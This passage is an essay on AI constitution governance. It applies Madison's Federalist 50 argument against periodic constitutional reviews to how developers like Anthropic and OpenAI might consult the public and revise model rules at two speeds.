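*Federalist* 50 argues against holding constitutional reviews at fixed dates. If the reviews are close together, the measures under review will be recent, and the passions surrounding them will distort the result. Reviews that are far apart will do little to restrain anyone, and abuses may take root before the next one. Madison's evidence was Pennsylvania, which elected a Council of Censors every seven years to check whether the constitution had been followed. When the council met in 1783 and 1784, it split into two fixed parties, and its leading members had been active in the disputes they were judging.

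That is only one case, from a state that was already bitterly divided. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009) studied constitutions since 1789 and estimated their life expectancy at 19 years. The match with Jefferson's figure is a coincidence, since constitutions tend to fall in political and social crises, not because a generation's turn has ended.

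They also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, more detailed, and written with more groups taking part. This counts against the idea that changing a document necessarily weakens it. But peace may make it easier for a country both to amend its constitution and to keep it, and a constitution that lasts doesn't necessarily serve people well.

Some American states follow a version of Jefferson's rule. New York, for example, must ask its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention. In 2017, about 83% said no, so the state consulted the public without reopening the whole constitution. Madison largely passes over the distinction between consulting and reopening in his argument against periodic appeals to the public. An AI developer could likewise ask the public every year whether any part of its rules needs reconsidering, and begin a full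 revision only if enough people say yes.

### How far the argument carries over

Madison's point about respect applies least well to a model's rules. A state needs citizens and officials to obey its constitution, and they may obey more readily if it is old. A developer uses its document to create and grade training data, so a rule doesn't have to be old for the model to follow it. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Anthropic's constitution, warns in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that the word "constitution" can mislead for this reason. He suggests that such a document may be more like a guide to raising a model than like a law.

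Frequent revision causes a different problem here, because people can no longer predict what a model will do. Carlsmith points out that a published constitution helps people tell intended behaviour from faults. It doesn't help if what counts as a fault changes from month to month. A business that has built a medical service on a model also needs time to test how a new rule affects its patients. Madison raised a similar problem in 1790, when he warned that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their expiry date.

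The danger of passion does apply here, and it is probably greatest on the subjects where OpenAI found the most disagreement. A survey about political content in the week before an election, or about self-harm just after a widely reported death, would capture a mood that might not last. If a rule is hurting people, the developer may have to change it immediately, but it can mark the change as temporary and ask the public a few months later whether to keep it.

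Fixed dates cause problems at much shorter intervals than Madison had in mind. Developers release new models several times a year, so even an annual review may examine rules written for a model that few people still use. A review soon after a release comes too early, because people haven't yet seen how the new model behaves. For a major change, a developer could use the release as the trigger for a consultation and hold it two or three months later.

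Jefferson and Madison also took for granted that the people could overrule their government, but when a developer consults the public, people can only advise it. A company could survey people every month, change nothing and still describe its rules as shaped by public input. The public can therefore learn little from how often a company asks unless it also publishes what people wanted and what it did in response, as OpenAI did in outline. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that build them, so many would want to check what a company did with their answers.

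Users who dislike a model's rules can switch to another model much more easily than citizens can change country. Carlsmith sees helping people choose between AI systems as one purpose of publishing a constitution. But switching is harder for someone whose employer chose the model or whose assistant holds years of notes. And switching doesn't help people who are affected by a model they never use, such as the target of a harassment campaign it helped write. A consultation limited to users would leave these people out.

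A country also needs a single rule on most matters, while a model can follow different rules for different people. OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and that there may eventually be several sets of defaults. If 60% of users want blunt answers and 40% want gentle ones, each person can choose a setting without a vote. The public then has considerably fewer questions to answer, but it still needs a say in the starting setting, which many people will never change, and in the limits on what users may choose.

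### Revising at two speeds

A developer can keep some stability without fixing every rule by revising principles slowly and details quickly. The rules Anthropic and OpenAI have published already allow this. Anthropic's more specific guidelines have to fit within its constitution, so the company can change a guideline without changing the principles above it. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and says public input is less likely to change the higher-ranked ones.

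A developer might, for example, consult people about details every few months and about principles every two years, with an earlier review if the model gains an important new ability. People can judge from a few examples whether an assistant should mention a doctor in every answer about headaches, and a bad choice about such a detail is easy to reverse. Principles deserve a slower process with time for discussion, which ranking sample answers doesn't provide. If asked whether the assistant may deceive a user for the user's own good, for instance, people might answer differently after hearing the arguments.

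There are also good reasons not to let a survey settle some principles. In its internal review, OpenAI considered whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, a risk participants couldn't see from individual prompts. Even if 70% of people preferred a more permissive answer, that wouldn't justify exposing everyone else to that risk.

But the developer decides which rules are principles, and it has an interest in the result. It could protect a rule from the public, such as one about how the model discusses the company's own products, by calling it a principle. It could also make an important change quickly by calling it a detail. Such a change may look minor. For example, replacing "always" with "usually" in a rule about asking before spending money could affect millions of people.

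A developer can reduce the problem by classifying changes by their effects. For example, it could keep 1,000 test prompts, compare the preferred answers under the old and new rules, and agree in advance that any revision changing more than 50 answers gets the slow process. The comparison should start from the last version that went through that process. Otherwise small changes could accumulate unnoticed, as the monthly steps did when the alarm measured only the latest change. Ten revisions that each change 30 answers could together change as many as 300 without triggering the slow process.

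The count will miss rules that are important but rarely apply, such as those on biological weapons or on accepting shutdown, so these should go on the slow list by name. The count also depends on who chose the prompts. OpenAI chose its own and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback, whereas participants in the 2023 exercise could add rules that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. A developer could reserve a fifth of each round for questions that participants submitted in the previous round.

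Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, suggests that Anthropic promise to ask the main author of Claude's constitution and the latest Claude Opus model about any change to it, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. He doesn't want anything as demanding as the American rule that three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment. The author and the model can't speak for the public, but a developer could make the same promise about a public consultation. It would keep the final decision, and people would know when it had gone against them.

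Every couple of years, the developer could also show people a list of rules and ask which ones it shouldn't be able to change without consulting them first. If most people choose the rule about spending money and the developer has classified it as a detail, the developer should reclassify it or explain publicly why it won't.
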